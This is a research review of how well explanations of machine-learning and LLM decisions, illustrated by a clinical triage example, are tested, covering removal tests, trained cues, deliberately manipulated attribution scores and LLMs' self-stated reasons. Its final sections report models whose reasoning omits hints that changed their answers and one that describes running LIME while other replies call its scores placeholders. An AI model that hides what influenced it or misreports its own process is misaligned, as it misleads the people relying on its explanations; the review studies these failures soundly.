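They list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed people to check the answer in five of these, and explanations clearly led to complementary performance only in those five. Complementary performance means that people and model together do better than either alone. In three other results, people and model achieved this with explanations, but also without them. Most of the rest used scores or highlights for features. The pattern fits the theory well, but the tasks varied widely, and the mazes and trivia questions that allow checking differ from loan decisions in many other ways.

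Two of their examples show when highlighted text lets a reader check a model's answer and when it doesn't. In the first, a model gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting words in an encyclopedia article. The reader can check the answer by reading one sentence. In the second, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer was "wowed" by the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find this out, which is the task she wanted help with.

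An attribution over text can therefore save work if the answer is stated somewhere in the text, the reader trusts the text, and nothing elsewhere in it could overturn the highlighted passage. "Does the note report chest pain at rest?" meets these conditions. "Does this patient need an urgent referral?" usually doesn't, because the rest of the note or the patient in front of the officer might change the answer. This favors systems like the telephone triage tool that breaks a recommendation into yes-or-no questions. Even then, a highlight can often confirm only a "yes", because it can't show that a symptom is absent from the note. Similarly, a path that runs into a wall in the maze doesn't prove that there is no way out.

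In all these cases, the reader checks the answer by reading the highlighted words, without using their attribution scores. Highlighting the evidence for the answer would help her just as much. It would help her more if the model reached the right answer from the wrong sentence, because attribution would then highlight the wrong sentence.

Attributions have the distinct advantage that they can reveal when a model relies on a bad reason. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they argue that revealing a bad reason seldom improves the decision. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. A model with a bad reason may also have the right answer, so a person who spots the bad reason knows only that she must judge the case from scratch.

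Guo, Ustun and Hullman think the theory is too narrow, because an explanation can also help by changing how people use information they already have. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about notes with a lot of shorthand doesn't verify any particular recommendation, but it could have prevented most of the officer's discrimination loss in the earlier example. Their point seems right, and it makes the word "only" in the theory too strong. But it gives little support to ordinary attributions, which don't show how often the model is wrong.

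### Cues trained on 21,263 human decisions

A developer who wants better decisions could train a model to write whatever explanations lead to them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method they call HD-RL. The task was to judge whether a short social-media post was written by a person or by an LLM. They collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-5.4 summarize each one and write a new post from the summary.

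Three leading LLMs then wrote cues for these posts, as two to six short instructions beginning "Look for". The cues never gave a verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public website read posts with cues and made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The researchers then used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" when they see a post with a given set of cues. An open LLM, Qwen 3.6, converts the post and cues into numbers. Five small neural networks each make a prediction from these numbers, and the simulator averages the five predictions. On new posts with two sets of cues each, the simulator picked the more helpful set 64.1% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but the volunteers' decisions were also noisy, with about four for each set of cues.

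Finally, they trained a copy of Qwen 3.6 to write cues of its own. It wrote eight sets for each post, and the training made the sets with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

*r* = log *q*

where *q* is the simulator's probability that a person would answer correctly. The logarithm makes very misleading cues especially costly. A fall in *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.69, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by only 0.12. Small penalties discouraged long cues and large departures from the original model.

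Shu and colleagues tested the result with 1,277 new participants, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Each participant saw one kind of cue or none. The percentages are estimates that allow for differences between participants and between posts:

| Source of the cues | Correct overall | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, post only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
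| Qwen without training | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Qwen with examples of helpful and misleading cues | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Qwen trained on which cues people prefer | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen trained to classify the posts correctly itself | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen trained with a simulator of an LLM's decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Only HD-RL raised people's accuracy above 50% on posts written by an LLM. People chose the cues trained on preferences over untrained ones 62.2% of the time, but those cues helped them little. Replacing the volunteers' decisions with an LLM's also removed most of the gain. With the original cues, the LLM was right 76.4% of the time while people were nearly guessing, so it was a poor substitute for them.

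The method worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Training on 11,615 decisions produced HD-RL cues that brought accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 50.7% for the speech alone and 51.2% for cues from an untrained model with examples.

These effects are large for research on explanations. The website didn't offer all the conditions at the same time, so some of the difference between them could come from who happened to visit. But this is unlikely to explain a gain of 13 percentage points, or a similar gain on the second task.

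However, the experiment tested a decision aid, not an attribution. Participants saw cues but no recommendation to accept or reject, so the results can't show whether such cues would reduce overreliance. The cues also weren't presented as explanations of a model's output.

It isn't clear that the cues taught people to read more carefully, either. One post by an LLM described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A cue could describe this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an LLM, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the cues by what they implied. For posts by an LLM, 81.4% of the HD-RL cues pointed towards an LLM, compared with under 40% for every other method. The cues may have worked largely by hinting at the answer, and the experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition that showed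 only a model's verdict. The version of Qwen trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time on its own, so a participant who always accepted its verdict would have done far better than one with HD-RL cues.

### Better decisions from false scores

The main objection to judging explanations by decisions is that the best explanation by this standard may contain nothing true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. This system would score very well because its highlights are a useful hint about whether the model is right, but it is strange to call such a hint an explanation. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) had already raised the ethical question of when it is wrong to alter an explanation to make it more persuasive.

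Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built something close to the imaginary system. Their participants saw a model's recommendation and a score for each feature, and made one of four decisions: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the scores they were shown. Then they started with random scores and adjusted the scores until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. They never consulted the model that had made the recommendation, and required only that the scores add up to a total that agreed with its recommendation.

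When Li and Yin aimed for accurate decisions, people did significantly better with the invented scores than with LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, toxicity, people were already over 80% accurate. When the researchers aimed for biased decisions, for example by pushing people to see men as high earners and women as low earners, decisions became significantly less fair in three tasks. People didn't notice anything in either case, and they rated the invented scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones.

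This complicates the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because people acted on one and made better decisions. But their only protection was the good intentions of whoever wrote the scores, and they couldn't tell good intentions from bad. The scores that improved decisions also depended on a better answer that Li and Yin already had and could have shown openly, which came from a formula combining the model's recommendation with people's independent judgement.

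### What the objection rules out

Supporters of the decision-theoretic view can reply that it doesn't require false scores. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, kept the Shapley formula and the real model but changed the value function. Their ILIV-SHAP scores measure how much each feature contributes to the part of the model's prediction that would improve people's own decisions. In an experiment, 421 participants guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers had disguised two features, including the quality of the materials, so that only the model could use them. People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the prediction alone, by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP scores, and by 6.94 when the screen also highlighted the features with high ILIV-SHAP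 scores.

The gain is small, and the researchers designed the experiment so that the model had information that people didn't. The experiment still shows that an explanation can be designed to improve decisions and still measure the model. To compute such scores for text, someone would first have to collect many decisions by officers working alone.

Fok and Weld argue instead that, for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. People often reach an answer by intuition and then work out a justification, which can be perfectly good even though it isn't how they got there. Likewise, a highlighted sentence can settle the question even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. A reader who can check the sentence is also hard to mislead, because she can see when it doesn't support the answer, which she couldn't do with Li and Yin's scores.

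The objection therefore has little force against explanations that help with the case itself and that the reader can check, such as the guideline rule or the sentence about Einstein's birthplace. It is stronger against cues like those from HD-RL, which point to something in the post but don't let the reader easily tell whether, for example, a balanced contrast is a sign of an LLM. Such cues are defensible if the screen presents them as advice about the post, and if somebody keeps testing after training whether they help, using cases with known answers. Shu and colleagues' simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with HD-RL cues, but they were right 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. For cues trained in other ways, its predictions were accurate or too low. Training against the simulator had evidently produced cues that depended on some of the simulator's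 mistakes as well as some of people's.

Developers, auditors and loan officers who have to explain a refusal need to know what the model did, so for them better decisions can't replace a faithful explanation. Their tasks are also decision problems, but the unknown is the model's real behavior, so a false explanation of it would score badly. When someone is deciding about one patient, the unknown is the patient's condition, and a false explanation of the model can still score well.

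## Do removal tests show what the model used?

A false explanation of a model can look true until someone checks it against the model. Researchers usually check with removal tests, in which they delete or mask features and measure how the output changes. They use these tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the earlier section on faithfulness, to decide which attribution methods are faithful. There are several reasons to doubt that the results show what a model used.

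### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate one selection of features at a time, while a deletion curve evaluates a whole ranking. The tester starts with the full text, deletes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty text and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise early and the area large.

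The triage note mentions chest pain (A), an abnormal ECG (B) and glasses (C), and either of the first two is nearly enough for an urgent referral. Three possible rankings of the sentences give these curves:

| Ranking | Output as sentences are deleted | Area | Output as sentences are added | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 |
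| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.47 |

The correct ranking does best on both curves, and the ranking with the glasses on top does worst. The ranking A, C, B, which puts the glasses above the ECG, does nearly as badly as the worst ranking on deletion but nearly as well as the best on insertion.

The two curves can also disagree on real text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) computed both curves for eight attribution methods on decoder-only models, LLMs that write text one word at a time. They deleted or added 5% of the text at each step and recorded how often the model's verdict flipped, so in their version a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller area is better for insertion. On film reviews, with the open model Llama, integrated gradients did slightly worse than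 a random ranking on deletion (0.169 against 0.177) but much better on insertion (0.128 against 0.172).

### Text that nobody would write

By the tenth step of a removal test, a film review has lost half its words. The model's prediction may then change only because the text is strange, which is why Madsen and colleagues made validity a condition.

Another of Huang and Chan's measures is a version of comprehensiveness on which 1 means that blanking the high-scoring words changed the output as much as blanking the entire text. When Llama answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the averages for different methods ran from 1.6 to 2.4, so blanking part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. A passage without its evidence for "yes" may support "no", which could explain some of the excess. But assigning scores at random gave an average of 1.9, and blanking random words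 should not favor either answer. The value also rises when blanking the entire text barely changes the output, because the measure divides by that change. A high value can therefore have little to do with which words the model used.

Removal methods may benefit from this problem because they compute their scores from the same kind of damaged text that the tests use. A model's odd reaction to that text can affect both the scores and the test results, and so count as agreement. In Huang and Chan's experiment, value zeroing, which scores each word by blanking it, had the best average deletion result on Llama.

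Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called remove and retrain. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring features from the training examples, trains a new model on what remains, and checks whether its accuracy falls further than after random deletions. Because the new model is trained on shortened texts, they are normal inputs for it. But the test shows how well the new model can do without the deleted features, which may not reflect what the original model used. If every ECG sentence were removed from the training notes, a new triage model would learn to rely on chest pain, and its accuracy might barely fall even if the original model had relied on the ECG. Each amount of deletion tested also requires a full training run.

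### Methods that keep more of the text

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed softer removal tests, which keep or blank each word at random instead of deleting a fixed number of top words. The word's score is the probability, so the sufficiency test keeps a word with a score of 0.9 nine times out of ten, and the comprehensiveness test blanks it nine times out of ten. The result therefore depends on all the scores, not only on the order of the top few.

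It also depends on how high the scores are overall. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text in the sufficiency test, and the more text remains, the easier it is for the model to give its original answer. Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama:

| Source of the scores | Words kept, on average | Sufficiency (higher is better here) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
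| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every real method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention weights. Random scores and Grad-ELLM both kept at least three times as many words as most of the other methods, so the test gave them higher scores for keeping more text.

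Huang and Chan's corrected tests, π-Soft-NS for sufficiency and π-Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, make every method keep or remove the same share of the text. Each test raises a method's scores to a power α, set so that their average equals a target share π. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The uncorrected sufficiency test keeps 50% of the words for the first method and about 36% for the second. The second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so the correction gives both methods identical scores and the same grade. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π, from 5% to 95%, and report the area under the resulting curve.

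With the correction, random numbers dropped to last place on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, another open model, as they should. On comprehensiveness, they still scored better than three of the eight real methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from the yes-or-no questions, where the values exceed 1. On the other four datasets it averages 0.55, compared with 0.57 for plain attention weights. Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM on these measures, choosing how many of the model's layers it should use separately for each dataset and model. The correction seems sound, but the ranking it produced is much less certain.

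Huang and Chan acknowledge that the corrected tests don't solve the problem of strange text either. They also found that most methods beat random numbers only when π was above 0.5, but they couldn't tell whether this was because the methods had ranked the top words badly or because the model needed more context to do the task.

### Evidence that appears more than once

A single deletion shows little in the triage note because two findings each support the referral. Real records can be far more repetitive. The same complaint may appear in the referral letter, the nurse's entry and the officer's own notes, and a deletion curve could then stay nearly flat until the last copy is deleted. A bad ranking also produces a flat start, so a tester who has only the curve can't tell repetition from a bad ranking. Deleting combinations of sentences would help, but even a ten-sentence note has 176 versions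 with up to three sentences missing.

Repetition also makes the word "used" ambiguous. Suppose the triage model relies only on the ECG when the note contains both findings, and relies on the chest pain when the ECG is missing. Deleting the ECG would then barely change the output, even though the original recommendation was based entirely on the ECG.

Huang and Chan ran two versions of their removal tests. In the main version, the model recomputes its attention weights after they blank out words, so it can draw more heavily on the words that remain. In the alternative, they hold the attention weights at their values for the full text, which limits this shift. For comprehensiveness on Llama, Grad-ELLM ranked first of the eight methods in the main version and seventh in the alternative.

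The better version depends on who is asking. An officer who doubts the ECG reading wants to know whether the recommendation would stay the same without it, so the test should let the model rely on the chest pain instead. A developer who wants to know how the model processed this note would learn more from the version with fixed attention.

### Answers without a single score

In the tests so far, the output was the probability of one verdict. When a model writes a paragraph, the tester also has to decide how much of the original answer survives a deletion. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of judging this. They told models to write short biographies using only the facts in a list. Each attribution method then selected facts as the source of a chosen sentence in each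 biography. The model rewrote the biography twice, once from those facts alone and once from all the others.

A good choice of facts should preserve the sentence when they are present and lose it when they are absent, so the researchers subtracted one result from the other. They measured whether the sentence survived by asking a separate classifier whether the new biography implied it, by finding the most similar sentence in the new biography, and by computing how probable the model found the original sentence given the shortened list. These are the differences for Llama, where higher is better:

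| How the facts were chosen | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own ratings of the facts | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI, the researchers' own method, is a small network that learns from a model's past answers which prompt sentences tend to go with which answer sentences. Word overlap involves no experiment on the model, yet it scores best by a wide margin when the measure is probability. When the measure is implication, it ranks sixth of the eight methods in the full comparison. Rezaee and colleagues treat implication as the gold standard and attribute word overlap's success on the other measures to copied wording. Their choice of gold standard is reasonable, but implication is also the only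 measure on which ESCI is competitive with LIME.

Decision-support software can avoid some of this by having the model output its recommendation as a fixed label, such as "urgent" or "routine", and testing only that label. The written advice that comes with the recommendation would still need a different test.

Deleting a fact from the prompt also doesn't delete it from the model's memory. A model that learned in training that Einstein was born in Ulm can write this without the prompt. The output then doesn't change after the deletion, even if the model copied the fact from the prompt the first time. Removal tests have the same problem when software pastes a clinical guideline into the prompt and the model learned a similar guideline in training.

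Rezaee and colleagues think the models' memory explains why so much survived in their experiment. Without the facts ESCI picked, the new biographies still averaged 0.51 for implication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no method brought this average below 0.42. But their classifier had to choose between "implies" and "contradicts", with no option for a biography that left the subject out. Some of the scores near 0.5 may come from such omissions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models remembered.

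### Influence that passes through the model's reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a removal test can also miss an input's influence if it leaves that reasoning in place. Suppose the triage model writes "The ECG suggests a heart attack" and then "Refer urgently". If the tester deletes the ECG from the note but keeps the reasoning, the model will probably still give "Refer urgently" a high probability, because the previous sentence supports it.

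Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that follows influence through the intermediate text. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary attribution method scores how much each sentence the model wrote depends on every earlier sentence, whether in the prompt or in the reasoning.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the shares for each written sentence add up to 1.
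3. It multiplies the shares along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and adds up the paths.

For example, suppose the reasoning sentence has 0.8 of the direct influence on the answer, the chest pain has 0.2 and the ECG has none. The ECG has 0.9 of the influence on the reasoning sentence, and the chest pain has 0.1. Direct attribution leaves out the reasoning sentence and assigns all the credit to the chest pain. CAGE assigns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 to the chest pain and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the ECG.

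Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured coverage, the proportion of real sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40% on average. For example, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437 with simple sentence removal on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

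This measure assumes that the model used every sentence needed to solve the problem, and used them about equally. That is natural to assume of someone who solves the problem properly, but the model may have done something else. Deletion curves don't need this assumption, and CAGE's gains on them were smaller but more consistent. It did better in all 80 of the main comparisons, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. Deletion curves still have the weaknesses of any removal test. The researchers replaced each deleted sentence with markers that normally signal the end of a text, which made the prompt unusual.

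CAGE's shares can also mislead, because they always add up to 1. If a model invented a raised troponin result and based its answer on it, CAGE would still assign all the credit to sentences in the prompt. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides evidence against the answer that an officer might well want to see, such as a sentence saying that the pain eases with antacids. Walker and Ewetz report that results got substantially worse when they relaxed either rule.

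### A model trained on missing words

Steerling-8B, a model trained by Madsen and colleagues, is meant to solve the problem of strange inputs. An ordinary LLM learns to predict the next word from intact text, but Steerling-8B learned to restore words that its developers had replaced with a mask. The proportion of masked words varied throughout training, so the mask became a normal input that means "no information at this position".

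Madsen and colleagues, though, compute their scores with integrated gradients instead of masking one word after another. Integrated gradients follow a path of blends between the mask and the actual word. In training, each position held either a word or the mask, never a blend, although they describe the path as made up of states the model trained on. Masking words outright would fit their argument better.

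Steerling-8B shows that a model of this kind can be fairly capable. Its average on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The company that built it also tracks four measures of interpretability, but all four concern the human-readable concepts inside the model. None tests whether the scores for input words predict what happens when someone masks those words. The case for the input scores therefore rests mainly on the training design, as the company describes it.

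The drop in capability is harder to work out. Madsen and colleagues report only "a small, fixed scaling offset", but this is the effect of adding the concepts. They don't isolate the effect of training on masked text, because they measured loss differently for masked and ordinary models and compared models only within each kind. Masking did cause some damage. They gradually raised the proportion of masked words towards 80%, and once it passed about half, Steerling-8B's score began to fall on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score ended at 0.298, about a quarter below its best, where guessing gives 0.25. In a short trial, further training on a better mix of texts brought it back up to 0.416.

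Even a perfect version of this training would solve only the problem of strange text, and removal tests would still miss repeated evidence. Masked training may make this worse, because it teaches a model to guess hidden words from the words around them. If the ECG result were masked next to "chest pain at rest", Steerling-8B might respond as if the result were probably abnormal. The test then wouldn't show an officer what the model would recommend if nobody had done an ECG.

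### Models with a planted rule

Researchers have no independent record of what the model used, so they can't tell which of these tests is wrong when the results disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that faithfulness measures often correlate weakly with one another, and that the method ranked highest by one measure may be ranked lowest by another.

Researchers could create such a record by planting the rule. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers add shortcut words to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether attribution methods rank them near the top. For triage, researchers could add the phrase "seen in room 4" to half of the training notes and label all of those notes urgent. Since the other half wouldn't contain the phrase, deleting it would leave a normal note. The researchers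 could then add and delete the phrase in new notes to confirm that it controls the recommendation.

Researchers could also use such models to check the removal tests themselves. If deletion curves favored the attribution methods that found the planted phrase, researchers would have some reason to trust the curves on similar models. A single phrase would make the check too easy, however, because it avoids most of the problems above. To study redundancy, researchers could plant two phrases, either of which is enough for an urgent referral, and see which methods give credit to both. To study memory, they could teach the model a fact in training and then repeat it in only some of the prompts. To study reasoning, they could train the model to turn the phrase into an intermediate statement and base its recommendation on that statement.

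Success on planted rules wouldn't prove that a method works on GPT-4o, whose recommendations may depend on many weak cues. Failure would be more informative, because if a method can't find the one phrase that decides the answer, an officer has little reason to rely on it for an ordinary note.

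## Can the model's own stated reasons replace an attribution?

An officer could skip all this testing and ask the LLM why it recommended a referral. The answer takes one call at most, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values on a ten-sentence note, and is in ordinary prose. A sentence such as "The chest pain or the ECG alone would be enough" also predicts the effect of every deletion from the triage note, which no list of scores can do. If stated reasons reliably described what had influenced the recommendation, computing an attribution would have little point.

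### Predicting a model's answers from its reasons

The best evidence for asking comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The researchers wrote out records from seven datasets as short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. Each of 18 LLMs, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, gave one of two possible answers and explained it. Five LLMs then predicted what the tested model would answer about a similar record that differed in at most two details. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is

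gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasons and 80% with them, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, meaning the reasons removed a third of the errors. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was about the same when the predictors received the model's intermediate reasoning instead of its explanation for users.

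Despite the average gain, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said its reason was to avoid actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The gain was 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes.

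The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations, depending on the model family, and 28% to 33% with the borrowed ones. The model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an LLM has no access to the process that produces its answers, but this result suggests that it has a little access. Still, the borrowed explanations were about nine-tenths as useful, probably because LLMs judge such cases in similar ways. An officer who wants to find a peculiarity of one model, such as a tendency to refer patients who wear glasses, needs the part of the explanation that another model couldn't have supplied.

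Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to treat stated reasons as arguments for the decision maker to weigh. An LLM could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. This is a sensible use of an LLM, but the list doesn't show what influenced the model's output.

### When an LLM explains a different model

Similar habits of judgment help little when an LLM has to explain a different kind of model. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two conventional models, a logistic regression and a large set of decision trees built with XGBoost, to predict loan defaults from 24 facts about each LendingClub borrower. For each prediction, they ranked the facts by contribution, using the regression's coefficients or SHAP. They then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500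 loans.

When the prompt contained the ranking and told the LLMs to copy it, they made one error in 3,000 outputs, writing "months" instead of "years" in the name of one fact. In the harder test, the LLMs saw only the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four most important facts themselves. The table gives the average share of the true top four they found, from the worst LLM to the best.

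| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 6% to 20% | 10% to 23% |
| Two worked examples in the prompt | 18% to 52% | 20% to 38% |
| Choosing four facts at random | 17% | 17% |

The copying result shows only that LLMs can reproduce a list. The unaided result isn't surprising either, because nothing in the prompt revealed how the model worked, so the LLMs had to rely on general ideas about lending. Those ideas sometimes matched the model less well than a random choice would have. A lender who sent such reasons to a refused applicant would be guessing which factors the model had used.

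In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o run experiments on BioLinkBERT, which classified medical articles by whether they reported methodologically rigorous studies. For each of 200 articles, GPT-4o masked every word or word fragment individually, then masked 100 to 300 combinations of its choice, and received the classifier's output each time. It then gave every word or fragment a score.

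The researchers tested the scores by masking fragments in order of importance and averaging the change in the classifier's probability, so a higher average is better. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.025 with one prompt and 0.029 with another, compared with 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. GPT-4o had enough data, since SHAP needed only 86 maskings for a text of 512 fragments. It evidently failed to turn hundreds of results into scores, which it had to do by writing out the numbers 20 at a time, at a cost of about a dollar per article. A newer LLM that can run code could calculate SHAP values instead, but those would be computed attributions, not the LLM's own account.

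### Self-reported scores and measured ones

An LLM that explains its own answer might do better, since it can at least draw on whatever produced that answer. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three open LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters estimate whether LendingClub borrowers would repay, using 21 facts about each loan. They computed SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model calls per loan. In a separate prompt, they asked each LLM whether each fact would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

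According to the paper's abstract, the LLMs' explanations "often fail to align" with the SHAP values. The detailed comparison shows less disagreement and covers only two facts about a loan. All three LLMs' explanations were correct about how the models used the loan's credit sub-grade. In all three explanations, a high debt-to-income ratio also counted against the borrower. The SHAP values were broadly consistent with this, except that very high ratios seemed to count in the borrower's favor for one model, Gemma.

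Neither the agreement nor the exception means much. The question about each fact didn't mention a particular loan, so the LLMs gave general opinions about lending, which can be right on average without explaining any one recommendation. Some of the SHAP values may also be wrong. AlMarri and colleagues estimated them from only four random orders of the facts, and the method mixes details from different borrowers, which can produce impossible loans, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G5.

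*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* reports a larger test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B matched records from ten datasets and scored how much each attribute, such as a title or a price, mattered in each case. The researchers then computed deletion curves for the models' accuracy, where a smaller area under the curve is better. The LLMs' own scores gave areas from 0.15 to 0.32, while two methods that compute scores by altering the records stayed below 0.1. Those methods have an advantage because the test also alters the records, but the gap was consistent.

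The self-reported scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. For Claude and Llama, the rankings from two different prompt styles usually had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means identical. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation averaged about 0.6. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how it had arrived at its scores, it most often described running LIME and gave the formula, but several replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders".

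Each LLM also proposed a change to the records that would reverse its answer. To check whether these proposals agreed with the scores, the researchers added up the changed attributes' share of the total score. If an LLM scores the title 0.6, the price 0.3 and the brand 0.1, then proposes changing only the price, the agreement is 0.3. A weakness of this measure is that a proposal that changes every attribute always gets 1. Depending on the prompt, average agreement was 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5, 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude and 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama. The paper's text describes Claude as the most consistent, which contradicts these figures. For single words instead of whole attributes, no model averaged above 0.25.

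A proposed change is easy to check because the software can make it and run the model again. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 proposed changes that reversed their own answers 64% to 67% of the time on a task about pairs of sentences, but only 31% to 38% of the time when classifying news articles. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware made its explanations less faithful by up to 3.9%. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also requires the change to be small, since rewriting the whole note would reverse almost any answer.

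The entity-resolution researchers used unreliable scores to choose what to test. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the attributes that an LLM names most often under three different prompts, then runs the computationally intensive tests mainly on those. It came close to the quality of full testing with much less computation. A clinic could similarly test the effect of deleting the findings an LLM names before testing every other sentence, but it would then be slow to find an influence that the LLM never mentions.

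### Influences that reasoning models leave out

Researchers can look for such omissions by adding an influence themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or information hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A 2025 test found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

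For hints that suggested what the user believed, the average was 53.9%. In a clinic, the officer may already have typed "probably indigestion" into the record. If that remark changes the recommendation and the reasons mention only the symptoms, the officer will think the LLM has independently confirmed her guess.

Whether she sees the reasoning may also matter. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their intermediate reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. This measure is crude because a model can mention a hint while denying that it made any difference. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Even so, a clinic that displays only the final answer is probably hiding the more informative text.

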